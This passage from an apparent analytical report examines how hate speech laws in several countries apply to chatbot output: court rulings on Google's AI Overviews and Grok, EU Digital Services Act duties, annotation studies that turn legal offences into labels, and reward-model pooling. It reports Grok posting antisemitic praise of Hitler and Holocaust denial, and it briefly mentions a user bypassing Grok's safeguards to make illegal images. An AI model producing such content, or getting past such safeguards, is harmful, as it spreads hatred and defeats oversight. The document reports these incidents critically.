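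The laws treat the statement differently because they list different groups. English law covers "nationality (including citizenship)", and in *R v Rogers* (2007) the House of Lords read identical words in another statute to include foreigners in general. Canada's list would cover immigrants from one country through their national origin, but a speaker who attacked "immigrants" without naming an origin might fall outside it. Caste is harder to fit into either list. An English employment appeal tribunal accepted in 2014 that caste can sometimes count as part of a person's ethnic origins, but a criminal court might not read the phrase that broadly. Indian law names caste, and the special statute against atrocities also applies if the targets belong to a Scheduled Caste and the speaker does not. The outcome would be less certain for other castes, because it is unsettled what intention section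 196 requires.

All five countries allow the worksheet, though Germany is the only one where it would be illegal without an exemption. On a campaign poster, the same slogan would normally be a crime in Germany but lawful in the other four. In 2024 a German court fined Björn Höcke, an AfD politician and former history teacher, for using "Everything for Germany" in a campaign speech. A classifier trained on his case to block the slogan would also block the worksheet, unless its training data included lawful uses.

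### Why the laws have no order from strict to lax

In the plainest sense, one law is stricter than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and something more. Few of these laws are stricter than another in that sense. Germany punishes the leaflet without separate proof that it promotes hatred. India requires that proof, but it may punish a satire that Germany would probably leave alone. England can convict a speaker for insulting a nationality if hatred was likely but unintended, while Canada requires that the speaker intended to promote hatred or foresaw it as nearly certain. Yet Canada can convict someone for promoting hatred of women or transgender people, whom the English stirring-up offences do not cover.

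Germany is strictest on the Nazi past, India on insults to religion and caste, and England on unintended racial hatred, while Canada's law names the widest range of groups. No country is strictest overall, but the United States is the most permissive of the five on all the test statements.

Other measures of strictness also give conflicting rankings. England has the longest maximum sentence for the main offence, at seven years, followed by Germany with five, India with three and Canada with two. But a case can begin most easily in India, where police must normally act on a complaint that discloses an offence. England requires the Attorney General's approval to prosecute someone for stirring up hatred, and Canada requires it for wilfully promoting hatred.

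A harm standard that varies only from permissive to strict would therefore misrepresent these laws. A setting strict enough to block the leaflet for German users might also block the satire, which German law probably allows. If a developer instead blocked everything that any of the five countries forbids, its model would refuse English users' requests for a kind of ridicule that Parliament expressly protected.

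The five countries' laws still share a small common core. All five punish a speaker who deliberately urges a crowd to attack people because of their race, nationality or religion, when the attack is likely to follow at once. They also punish serious threats of violence against members of such groups. When an attack is not likely to follow at once, the United States does not punish calls for violence, but the other four generally still punish deliberate public calls for violence against a racial or national group. Most of these four also punish extreme dehumanising attacks on such a group when the speaker means to spread hatred, although Indian courts may require an intention to cause disorder. Of the four test statements, only the speech about vermin comes close to this core.

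## Do these laws apply to what a chatbot writes?

The hate speech laws of Germany, India, England and Canada are written for a person who chose the words, meant something by them and addressed other people. A chatbot's answer may have no such author. The user didn't write it, the developer's staff never saw it, and often only the user will read it. No court appears to have convicted a developer over hateful text that its chatbot composed. The nearest decisions are civil rulings about false statements. Officials have also opened inquiries into Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

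### Whose words are they?

The speaker could be the user who typed the request, the deployer that offers the chatbot to the public, or the developer that trained the model. Google both develops and deploys the AI summaries in its search results, while a shop that runs a customer-service bot on OpenAI's model is only a deployer.

The law is clearest about a user who asks for a hateful leaflet and then hands it out. The offence is distributing the leaflet, so it makes no difference whether the user wrote it, copied it or had a model compose it. Cases are harder when the chatbot's words reach readers directly. xAI has tried to hold a user responsible even for what Grok itself produced, suing someone it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Holding the user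 responsible makes sense when they deliberately bypass a safeguard, but not when they ask an ordinary question and get an unlawful answer.

The Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop spreading most of the claims about a publishing house in an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results. The overview appeared when someone searched Google for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. It began with "Yes", described subscription traps and linked the publisher to dubious companies with which it had no connection. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach of the order.

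Google had argued that readers could see from the links that the information came from other websites. The judges replied that the overview organised and worded the material in its own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They held that these were Google's own statements, because only Google controls the system. Since the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims, the publisher would have nobody to sue if Google were not responsible. Google also could not use the exemption in EU law for companies that merely host other people's material. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual. The decision is a preliminary injunction, and Google told Connor, a DW reporter, that it would appeal.

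A Hamburg court had reached a similar result in September 2025, after Grok stated on X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from federal funds. LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true, and the court decided without a hearing, so its reasoning is brief.

Other German judges disagree. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker. The court reasoned that users understand the AI's summaries as drawn from other websites and that the operator provides only the technical framework. Grünecker considers this closer to how AI search works. The reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot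 that answers without consulting any website, because there is no other author to point to.

None of these cases concerned hatred. The Munich court's approach also depends on what an average reader would take the company to be saying, which varies with the request. If a user asks whether a religious minority is dangerous and the model answers "yes", that is an assertion much like the one about the publisher. But a user who asks for a racist villain's monologue knows the model wrote it on request and would hardly take it for Google's opinion.

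### Whose intent counts?

Courts look for intent in people, not in language models, so a prosecutor has to find a person with the state of mind that the offence requires. That person is often the user, but can also be a deployer. In 2024, for example, the American social network Gab offered a chatbot with a system prompt instructing it to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated. Whoever wrote that prompt wanted the chatbot to deny the Holocaust, even without knowing the exact sentences it would produce.

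Most developers, by contrast, train their models to avoid such text. They know that some answer among billions will be hateful, but under German law intent requires accepting a risk as well as knowing about it. Someone who seriously trusts that the harm won't happen is only negligent. A developer that tested its model and trained it to refuse has good evidence of that trust.

This defence is weaker once a company has been told about past outputs. Suppose a user reports that a certain question regularly leads a public chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and the company leaves the chatbot unchanged for a month. Its managers can no longer say that they trusted the safeguards on that question. The report proves less about other questions, because staff who learn of a fault concerning Auschwitz learn little about how the chatbot handles caste insults. It also matters who read the report. German criminal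 law punishes only individuals, although the authorities can fine a company for its managers' offences. If a contractor closes a complaint without anyone senior reading it, the complaint may therefore prove nothing about what the managers knew. This gives a company some incentive not to look closely at what its model writes.

Notice has a different role in civil law. The Munich judges could issue their injunction without finding Google at fault. They did not have to decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. A similar overview appeared eight days after the first complaint. The judges refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, reasoning that Google could compare the overview with the pages it was based on. A company can't identify a hateful answer by comparing it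 with its sources. It has to decide what the words mean and whether they attack a group's dignity, a legal judgement that German courts often get wrong.

### Private answers and public posts

An answer that appears only on one user's screen often falls outside hate speech law. Canada exempts private conversation from its offence of wilfully promoting hatred. In England, the offence of publishing racially inflammatory material requires distribution to the public or a section of it. But under section 130(2) of the German Criminal Code, it can be an offence to supply a single person under 18 with material that incites hatred. A private answer to a minor may therefore meet that part of the offence, though a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

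Grok's replies on X are different because anyone on the network can read them. A false answer about Auschwitz in Grok's private app misleads only the user who asked, but the same answer under a post on X is a publication, and a large audience may see it before any employee does.

It is less clear how the law would treat a chatbot that gives millions of users similar hateful answers in private. A prosecutor could argue that a service open to everyone makes those answers available to the public. A defence lawyer could reply that the chatbot writes each answer only when a user asks for it, and that the next user may get different words. The Munich decision doesn't settle this, because a false statement can damage a business even if it reaches only a few customers.

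### The official response to Grok's posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames. xAI took down posts after complaints, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). It apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. These included directions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The instructions would help a prosecutor show that someone wanted an offensive chatbot, but not that they wanted an antisemitic one. The posts do not appear to have led to criminal charges.

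Turkey acted the next day, after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, in replies to Turkish users. A court in Ankara blocked access to about 50 posts, citing public order. The chatbot itself remained available, although news outlets called the order Turkey's first ban on an AI tool. Prosecutors opened an investigation, but no trial appears to have followed. This was not really a hate speech case, because insulting the president is a separate crime in Turkey, with a sentence of up to four years.

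The French inquiry comes much closer to the hate speech laws. In November 2025, a Grok reply in French to a neo-Nazi already convicted of Holocaust denial in France described the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau as built for disinfection against typhus, not mass murder. The reply stayed up for three days and received more than a million views, according to Irish Legal News' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial*. DW reported that a later Grok post called the reply wrong and cited the historical evidence. Three government ministers reported Grok's posts to the police, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The Paris prosecutor's office added the matter to an existing investigation of X and said it would examine how the AI works, as quoted in European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*.

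Denying the Holocaust in public has been a crime in France since 1990, punishable by up to a year in prison, and the reply was plainly public. It is harder to establish who committed the offence. Under French press law, liability falls first on the director of a publication and then on the author, and companies are generally exempt from criminal liability for such offences. Prosecutors may have to show that a particular person is responsible for a reply that nobody at xAI approved.

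In January 2026 prosecutors extended the case to sexual deepfakes made with Grok, and in February they searched X's Paris offices, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April. Investigating judges then took over, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France this step comes before any decision to hold a trial. The request was apparently still pending in late August, when Noude reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) that the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was calling for the same step in a forthcoming book. Musk had earlier called the investigation politically motivated.

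### What the Digital Services Act requires of ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties for online services according to their type and size. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties this brings. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, these include assessing and mitigating the risk that the service and its algorithms spread illegal content. OpenAI must also consider risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so it could not safely comply by blocking everything doubtful.

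The DSA has no hate speech standard of its own. It defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law, or the law of a member state if that law is compatible with EU law. OpenAI therefore has to take account of Germany's rules on trivialising Nazi crimes, even where other member states are more lenient. But the duty concerns the service as a whole, so a single hateful answer does not prove a violation, though ignoring a known pattern of such answers might. A company that must assess a risk also cannot easily defend itself by saying it never examined that risk. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

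How much of ChatGPT the duty covers is disputed. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. A request to write a speech against immigrants involves no search, and The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports that such conversations may remain largely outside the designation. The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform instead, but that category is designed for services that spread their users' material. Using it might also have supported an argument that OpenAI merely hosts what its model writes.

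Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA could allow more supervision. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The DSA requires a search engine to assess its "related systems" as well, and they argue that these could include the chat function. This reading is plausible because the same model writes both search and chat answers, but the Commission had not yet published the full decision on 4 September.

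Grok is an easier case because X has been a very large online platform since 2023 and Grok's replies appear on it. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok, including the spread of illegal content (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land notes that the Commission will also ask whether X submitted a risk assessment before it deployed features that could substantially change its risks. The Commission can answer both questions without deciding who the speaker was or what anyone intended.

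### Section 230 and protected speech in the United States

In American law, the speaker question falls under Section 230, a 1996 statute that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. The protection does not cover information the service helped create, and a developer whose model composes a new paragraph seems to have done that. Justice Gorsuch suggested this reading during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, agree that it does not protect chatbots' own output.

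Developers can cite older cases about search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google when an automatically shortened search result made it look as if a man had been involved in a child indecency case. But Google had displayed fragments of another website's text, while a chatbot can generate an accusation that appears on no website.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, faced a lawsuit for embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google, reasoning that the overview was understandable on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable.

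Section 230 matters less for hateful speech than for defamation, because hateful opinions about a group rarely create liability in the United States. A more important question for legislators is whether the First Amendment covers what a model writes.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on that question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because its users have a right to receive speech from any source. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not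 explained why words strung together by a language model count as expression. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Conway drew on Justice Barrett's doubt in *Moody* about whether an algorithm's choices express anybody's view. Developers can reply that the model follows a constitution they wrote, but if the output is their own speech, it is hard to argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided it. A federal appeals court applied that reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and so Section 230 did not protect them.

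A state law against hateful chatbot answers would probably fail even if Conway's doubts are right. Users have their own right to receive ideas, and a legislature that banned only demeaning answers would be choosing between viewpoints, as St. Paul did with its ordinance. The law would have a better chance if courts decided that chatbot output is merely a product and that users have no right to receive it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either point.

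### Orders that reach other countries

People can use a chatbot from almost anywhere, so a court also has to decide whether its country's law applies and how far its order extends. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the Hamburg court accepted the case because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, not because Germans could open Grok. An English answer to a user in Chicago would not meet that test merely because a German could have asked the same question.

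The best-known dispute about foreign hate speech law began in 2000, when two French anti-racism organisations complained that people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's auction pages. A Paris court ordered Yahoo to make the pages inaccessible from France or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were, but experts appointed by the court estimated that it could identify about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses, and up to 90 percent if it also asked them for their location. Yahoo then banned most such items everywhere, but denied that the order was the reason.

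Yahoo also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable, and a federal trial judge did so in 2001 on First Amendment grounds. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without deciding whether the First Amendment blocked the order. France could still enforce the judgment against any staff or assets the company had in France, but American courts might refuse to enforce it.

European courts can go further than the Paris court did. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a corrupt oaf and a traitor, along with copies of it. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law allows but does not require national courts to order removal worldwide, if this is consistent with international law. It also allowed orders to cover posts with an "equivalent" meaning, but only if the wording is so similar that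 the company can find them without making its own legal assessment.

That condition is hard to apply to a language model. Facebook can search its stored posts for a sentence, whereas a model may express the same insult in words it has never produced before. To block every version, a developer would have to judge the meaning of each new answer, which is the independent assessment the Court of Justice did not want to impose on Facebook.

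An Australian judge took a more cautious view of worldwide orders in 2024. After a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, told X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X blocked them in Australia, but the regulator wanted them hidden everywhere, partly because Australians could get round the block with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Justice Kennett refused to extend a temporary worldwide order because the statute required X to take only reasonable steps, and he held that these did not include deciding what people in every other country may see. He added that an American court would probably not have enforced the order. The regulator dropped the case the following month. The case concerned violent footage rather than hatred, but the argument about other countries'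 laws applies to both.

In each of these disputes, the company could leave a stored item online in one country and hide it in another. A model's answer doesn't exist until a user asks for it. To comply with a German order, a developer can filter answers for users in Germany or retrain the model. If it retrains its only set of weights, users in Chicago will also get the answer that the German court required, although no court ordered the change for them.

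## Can legal definitions be turned into labels that people and models apply consistently?

A developer that wants its model to follow German or Indian law needs correctly labelled examples of text that the law forbids and text that it allows, which it can use to train a reward model or test a safety classifier. Most hate speech datasets don't provide such examples, because their labels don't follow any particular country's law. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions, 116 from legislation, and found that researchers often borrow a definition from another paper, a law or a platform's policy. One team that labelled tweets in Levantine Arabic used a definition covering gender and sexual orientation, which the Syrian, Jordanian and Israeli legal definitions in the collection do not mention.

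A few teams have started from the law instead. They usually divide an offence into yes-or-no questions, have annotators answer each one separately, and combine the answers by a fixed rule.

### Splitting an offence into questions

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, applied this method to the EU Framework Decision of 2008, which sets the minimum that every member state must punish. In simplified form, their scheme asks four questions about a post:

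1. Does it refer to a group of people, or to a person as a member of one?
2. Is the group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin?
3. Does the post incite hatred against the group?
4. Does it incite violence against the group?

punishable = (1) AND (2) AND ((3) OR (4))

The Framework Decision does not define incitement, so the team took definitions from German case law. To incite hatred, words must do more than express rejection or contempt. They must be capable of creating or strengthening a hostile attitude, and the speaker must intend this. The definition of violence includes forcible expulsion. For "foreigners" and "refugees", the answer to question 2 is "no" because the terms are too general. The team's examples, translated from German, show how the rule works.

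| Post | Group? | Protected trait? | Hatred or violence? | Punishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stupid as do-gooders are!" | Yes | No | Neither | No |
| "Left-wing sons of bitches! Shoot 'em all!" | Yes | No | Violence | No |
| "Still too few synagogues on fire." | Yes | Yes | Violence | Yes |
| "Muslims are all rapists! Protect our German women!" | Yes | Yes | Hatred | Yes |

The scheme omits the conditions that member states may add, such as the reference to public peace in Germany's section 130(1). Its labels therefore describe the EU minimum and can differ from national law.

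Separate answers are more useful than a single verdict because a developer can reuse some of them for other countries. A post demanding the castration of gay men gets a "no" on question 2 under the EU minimum. The developer could change that answer to "yes" to apply Canada's list of protected groups, without having anyone reread the post. The answers about hatred are harder to reuse, because Canadian law requires an extreme emotion, while under English law a speaker can be convicted of stirring up racial hatred without intending to.

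### What the early studies found

To test their method, Zufall and colleagues asked German prosecutors to judge 156 posts under section 130. Volunteers had invented the posts, because prosecutors who saw a real post that was punishable would have had to open an investigation. The prosecutors relied on their legal training and largely agreed with one another. Laypeople who received only the text of section 130 agreed very little, while those who answered separate questions agreed more, both with each other and with the prosecutors.

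Two paid laypeople then labelled about 1,000 German posts under the EU scheme, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them as a check. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call 10 percent of posts punishable, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, mostly by both saying "no". If they agree on 90 percent, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

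Across the three pairings of annotators, kappa was 0.52 to 0.70 for whether a post targeted any group and 0.52 to 0.69 for whether it incited anything, but only 0.33 to 0.43 for the final verdict. Annotators agreed much less on incitement to hatred (0.00 to 0.39) than on incitement to violence (0.56 to 0.74). The figures for hatred are uncertain because only 14 posts in the whole set ended up with that label. Still, a single "punishable" label would have hidden where annotators disagreed.

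Only 40 of the roughly 1,000 posts were punishable. The share was under 1 percent among 425 tweets that an earlier project had marked as abusive or insulting. It was only 13.5 percent among the invented posts, even though they were written as attempts at incitement, probably in part because the EU minimum does not cover attacks on migrants in general. A model trained to refuse all content labeled abusive in ordinary datasets would refuse far more than this law requires.

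The team also trained a small German language model on the labels. A model trained directly on the verdict had a precision (the share of flagged posts that were punishable) of 0.69 and a recall (the share of punishable posts that it flagged) of 0.28. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.39. Separate models for the group and the conduct, combined by the rule, reached an F1 of 0.42. Splitting the offence thus helped people much more than it helped this model.

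Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, took eleven definitions from two sections of Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes, and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students labelled 488 English posts. At least three students labelled each post, and a majority vote decided the label. The students found that 22 posts met at least one definition and marked 28 as unclear. Their agreement was 0.623 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for larger groups. This is higher than in the EU study, but the students had an easier question, since meeting any one of the eleven definitions was enough and nine of them describe much the same conduct.

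The team then enlarged the dataset to 2,204 posts, partly by having the students edit harmless posts into violations, and tested several language models. GPT-4 did best, with an overall score of 92.5 out of 100. But about nine in ten posts broke no rule, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored almost as well. When the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear" were weighted equally, GPT-4's F1 was 41.4. Its explanations were even weaker. For example, it cited the criminal ban on advocating genocide for a comment calling women objects that a man can buy.

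Unlike those two studies, *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) asked the same experts to apply several countries' laws to the same posts. Three people with legal or criminological training labelled 100 tweets about women and immigrants under Greek, Italian and British law. An earlier project had already labelled all the tweets hateful. Each expert spent about ten hours on the work, including three studying the statutes. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian and 0.43 for British. The three experts unanimously considered only four tweets prosecutable under Greek law, nine under Italian and eight under British.

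The researchers turned the votes into a four-step scale: "prosecutable" if all three experts said so, "likely" for two votes, "unlikely" for one and "not prosecutable" for none. They measured a model's error as the average number of steps between its answers and the experts'. Always answering "not prosecutable" would have given an error of about 0.7 or 0.8. Two language models given no examples did worse, with errors between 1.07 and 1.94. Adding the text of the statute to the prompt reduced the error in only three of six comparisons. Smaller models trained on a hundred of the experts' judgements did better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.61.

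### What newer systems can do

Splitting an offence into separate questions works better with newer models. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) drew section 130(1) as a tree of questions joined by AND and OR, had a language model answer each question, and used an ordinary program to combine the answers. Von Cossel reports precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and recall of 0.82 to 0.89, depending on the model. Without this structure, the same models had precision of 0.34 to 0.49, so more than half of the posts they flagged were lawful. Von Cossel attributes this kind of error to models confusing what is offensive with what is illegal. The results need independent confirmation because von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group and the method is in commercial use.

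In one example from the paper, a post said that the "subhuman race of German potatoes", meaning ethnic Germans, should be wiped out. Von Cossel answers "yes" on the call for violence and on the protected group but "no" on public peace, because a majority is not vulnerable to exclusion in the same way, so the post is not an offence under section 130(1). German courts have instead rejected such cases because they do not consider Germans a clearly defined target. The verdict is the same, but the tree lets a lawyer see which step to dispute. The tree has no separate question about intent, although German law requires it.

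Work on other German offences supports the same conclusion. In a 2026 competition, teams built systems to detect criminal insult and defamation in social media posts. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) reports that including concrete legal knowledge and sample posts in the prompt improved results, but how the samples were chosen barely mattered.

Simply pasting in a definition has less effect. In *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bunovska (2026) compared six definitions: Bulgarian and Croatian law, the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two built from an academic framework. The framework breaks hate speech into components such as the target group and the type of attack. Bunovska used those components to relabel 3,634 short test sentences for each definition, then asked two small models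 to classify the sentences with and without the definition.

The definitions changed only 5 to 10 percent of the answers and never raised F1 by as much as 0.05. Legal texts and platform policies generally worked better than the framework's definitions, and most of them reduced false alarms. With the Croatian text, one model wrongly flagged 29 percent of permitted sentences, down from 43 percent. The Bulgarian law is the clearest test because it leaves out gender and sexual orientation. After reading it, the same model still flagged 54 percent of the sentences the law permits, down from 66 percent, so it mostly kept the standard it had learned in training. However, both models have about 3 billion parameters, and much larger ones may follow a definition more closely.

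In a companion thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) gave two somewhat larger models a Croatian legal definition of hate speech. Qwen 2.5 flagged sentences less readily and missed 18 percent of the hateful ones, compared with 3 percent under Reddit's policy. The legal definition had the opposite effect on Llama 3, which missed only 2 percent but flagged 47 percent of the harmless sentences. Dragomir did not relabel the sentences for each definition, so some of Qwen's "misses" may be correct under the narrower law.

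Performance on prepared test sentences is also a weak guide to performance on real traffic, where hate is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The annotators applied Twitter's own policy, not any country's law, and agreed with a kappa of 0.50. On average across the languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful.

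The rarity of hateful tweets is enough to make precision hard to achieve. If a classifier caught 90 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only 2 percent of the rest, then among 100,000 tweets it would find 261 of the 290 hateful ones and flag about 2,000 others. Only about one flag in nine would be right. GPT-5.1, which received a definition but no examples, also had high recall and very low precision. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the rarity of hateful tweets makes precision hard for them too. For the other classifiers, the team reported average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. The best scores for each language ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French.

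The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide what human moderators read first. A chatbot has to answer within seconds and can't wait for a moderator, but a developer could use such a ranking to choose which texts lawyers should label, since a random sample would contain almost nothing unlawful.

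### What the words alone cannot settle

An annotator who sees only a text often has to guess what the speaker intended, who the audience was, what the words were likely to cause, and who was speaking about whom, all of which matter in law.

Zufall and colleagues allowed annotators to treat a post as not punishable if it might be ironic, following the principle that doubt favours the accused. This is fair to speakers, but it means that some hateful posts count as lawful because annotators can't tell what the speaker intended.

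The experts in the three-country study struggled most with likely effect, because they could not tell from an isolated tweet whether it might incite violence. Two experts saw no necessary racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". The third judged it prosecutable after considering the date, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the Mexican border. Korre and colleagues point out that the instructions did not specify whether experts should use such background knowledge.

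The speaker's identity matters most for slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, because the same sentence may be an insult from an outsider and a joke from a member. In India, the speaker's social position also matters.

These gaps are wider for a chatbot's answer than for a tweet. The tweet had an author and an audience, even if the annotator knows nothing about them. When a user asks a chatbot for a speech about immigrants, nobody has delivered the speech yet, so there are no facts about its audience or effect. To label it, annotators have to assume some, for example that an adult will deliver it sincerely and in public. A developer could have them label the same text again on the assumption that a teacher will use it in class. If the label changes, it depends on more than the text, and a reward model that is given only the text will learn a compromise between the two cases.

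Models also miss context that is in the text. In Dragomir's tests, Llama 3 correctly classified only 3 percent of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it when given a basic definition. Its best result was 34 percent. A model that misses the word "wrong" in the same sentence needs more training examples of quotation and criticism, and adding facts about the speaker will not help it.

### Why annotators disagree

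Low agreement can come from a vague law, missing context or a poor annotation scheme. Each needs a different remedy, and a kappa score alone does not reveal the cause.

A poor labelling scheme is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix, and it seems to explain much of the disagreement among laypeople in the EU study. The prosecutors agreed on similarly short posts with no more context, so neither the law nor the missing facts made agreement impossible. Clearer questions and better training raised agreement but did not end the dispute over hatred.

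If a post lacks context, better questions won't supply it, so the developer has to add the missing facts or state what annotators should assume. One test is to have the same experts label the same posts with and without background information. If they agree more with the background information, missing context caused at least some of the disagreement.

The three-country study offers some evidence of vagueness. The same people read the same tweets, with the same facts missing, yet agreed much less under Greek law than under British law. Something about the Greek law, or the English translation they read, must have contributed. But the sample was small, two of the three experts were still students, and they had to learn three legal systems in a few hours. Practising Greek prosecutors might agree much more.

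When a law is vague, a detailed manual can produce agreement without settling what the law means. If a developer tells its annotators that "hatred" always includes calls for deportation, their kappa will rise, but they will be agreeing on the developer's reading, which a court may reject. Keeping the split vote is more honest. Korre and colleagues did this with their four-step scale, although two votes out of three do not mean that a prosecution is likely. A majority vote, which Luo and colleagues used, discards the fact that one trained reader disagreed.

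### What a label can honestly claim

The studies use similar words for different claims. In the EU study, "punishable" means that a text met every condition in a simplified scheme. In the Canadian study, "violates" can mean only that a post broke TikTok's rules. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), another entry in the German competition, used a stricter instruction, in which "true" means that the post meets the elements of a criminal offence, judged by the law and not by anyone's feelings.

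Police can open a case on suspicion, and a prosecutor can charge someone when the evidence seems strong enough, but a conviction requires a court to find that the accused wrote the words, had the required intent and has no defence. A higher court may then disagree. Imran Pratapgadhi's poem would be labelled "yes" if the label meant that Indian police would investigate, but "no" if it meant that the Supreme Court would let the case continue.

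A trained annotator who has only the text can reasonably apply a label such as "if an adult published this in Germany and meant it, a prosecutor could charge it under section 130(1)". That label specifies the law, the assumed facts and the stage of the process. The label "a court would convict" requires evidence that no dataset of isolated posts contains. If a developer has its model refuse everything a prosecutor could charge, the model will also block text that courts would protect. The developer should attribute those refusals to caution, since the law did not require them.

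## What happens when one reward model learns from conflicting standards?

Suppose a developer pools preference data from India, Germany and the United States and fits one reward model to all of it. A user asks for a comic booklet that portrays the founder of a major religion as a fraud, and annotators choose between an answer that complies and one that refuses. In this invented example, 10 percent of the Indian annotators prefer the answer that complies, compared with 70 percent of the Germans and 95 percent of the Americans.

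### How pooling averages the annotators

Let w_j be country j's share of the comparisons, and p_j the probability that an annotator there prefers compliance. Compliance then wins this share of all comparisons:

p̄ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that compliance wins with probability sigmoid(d), where d is the score for complying minus the score for refusing. Its average penalty is

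L(d) = −p̄ · ln(sigmoid(d)) − (1 − p̄) · ln(1 − sigmoid(d))

The slope of L is sigmoid(d) − p̄. The penalty is therefore lowest where sigmoid(d) equals p̄, which means

d = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

The reward gap is the log-odds of the weighted average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for any number of groups.

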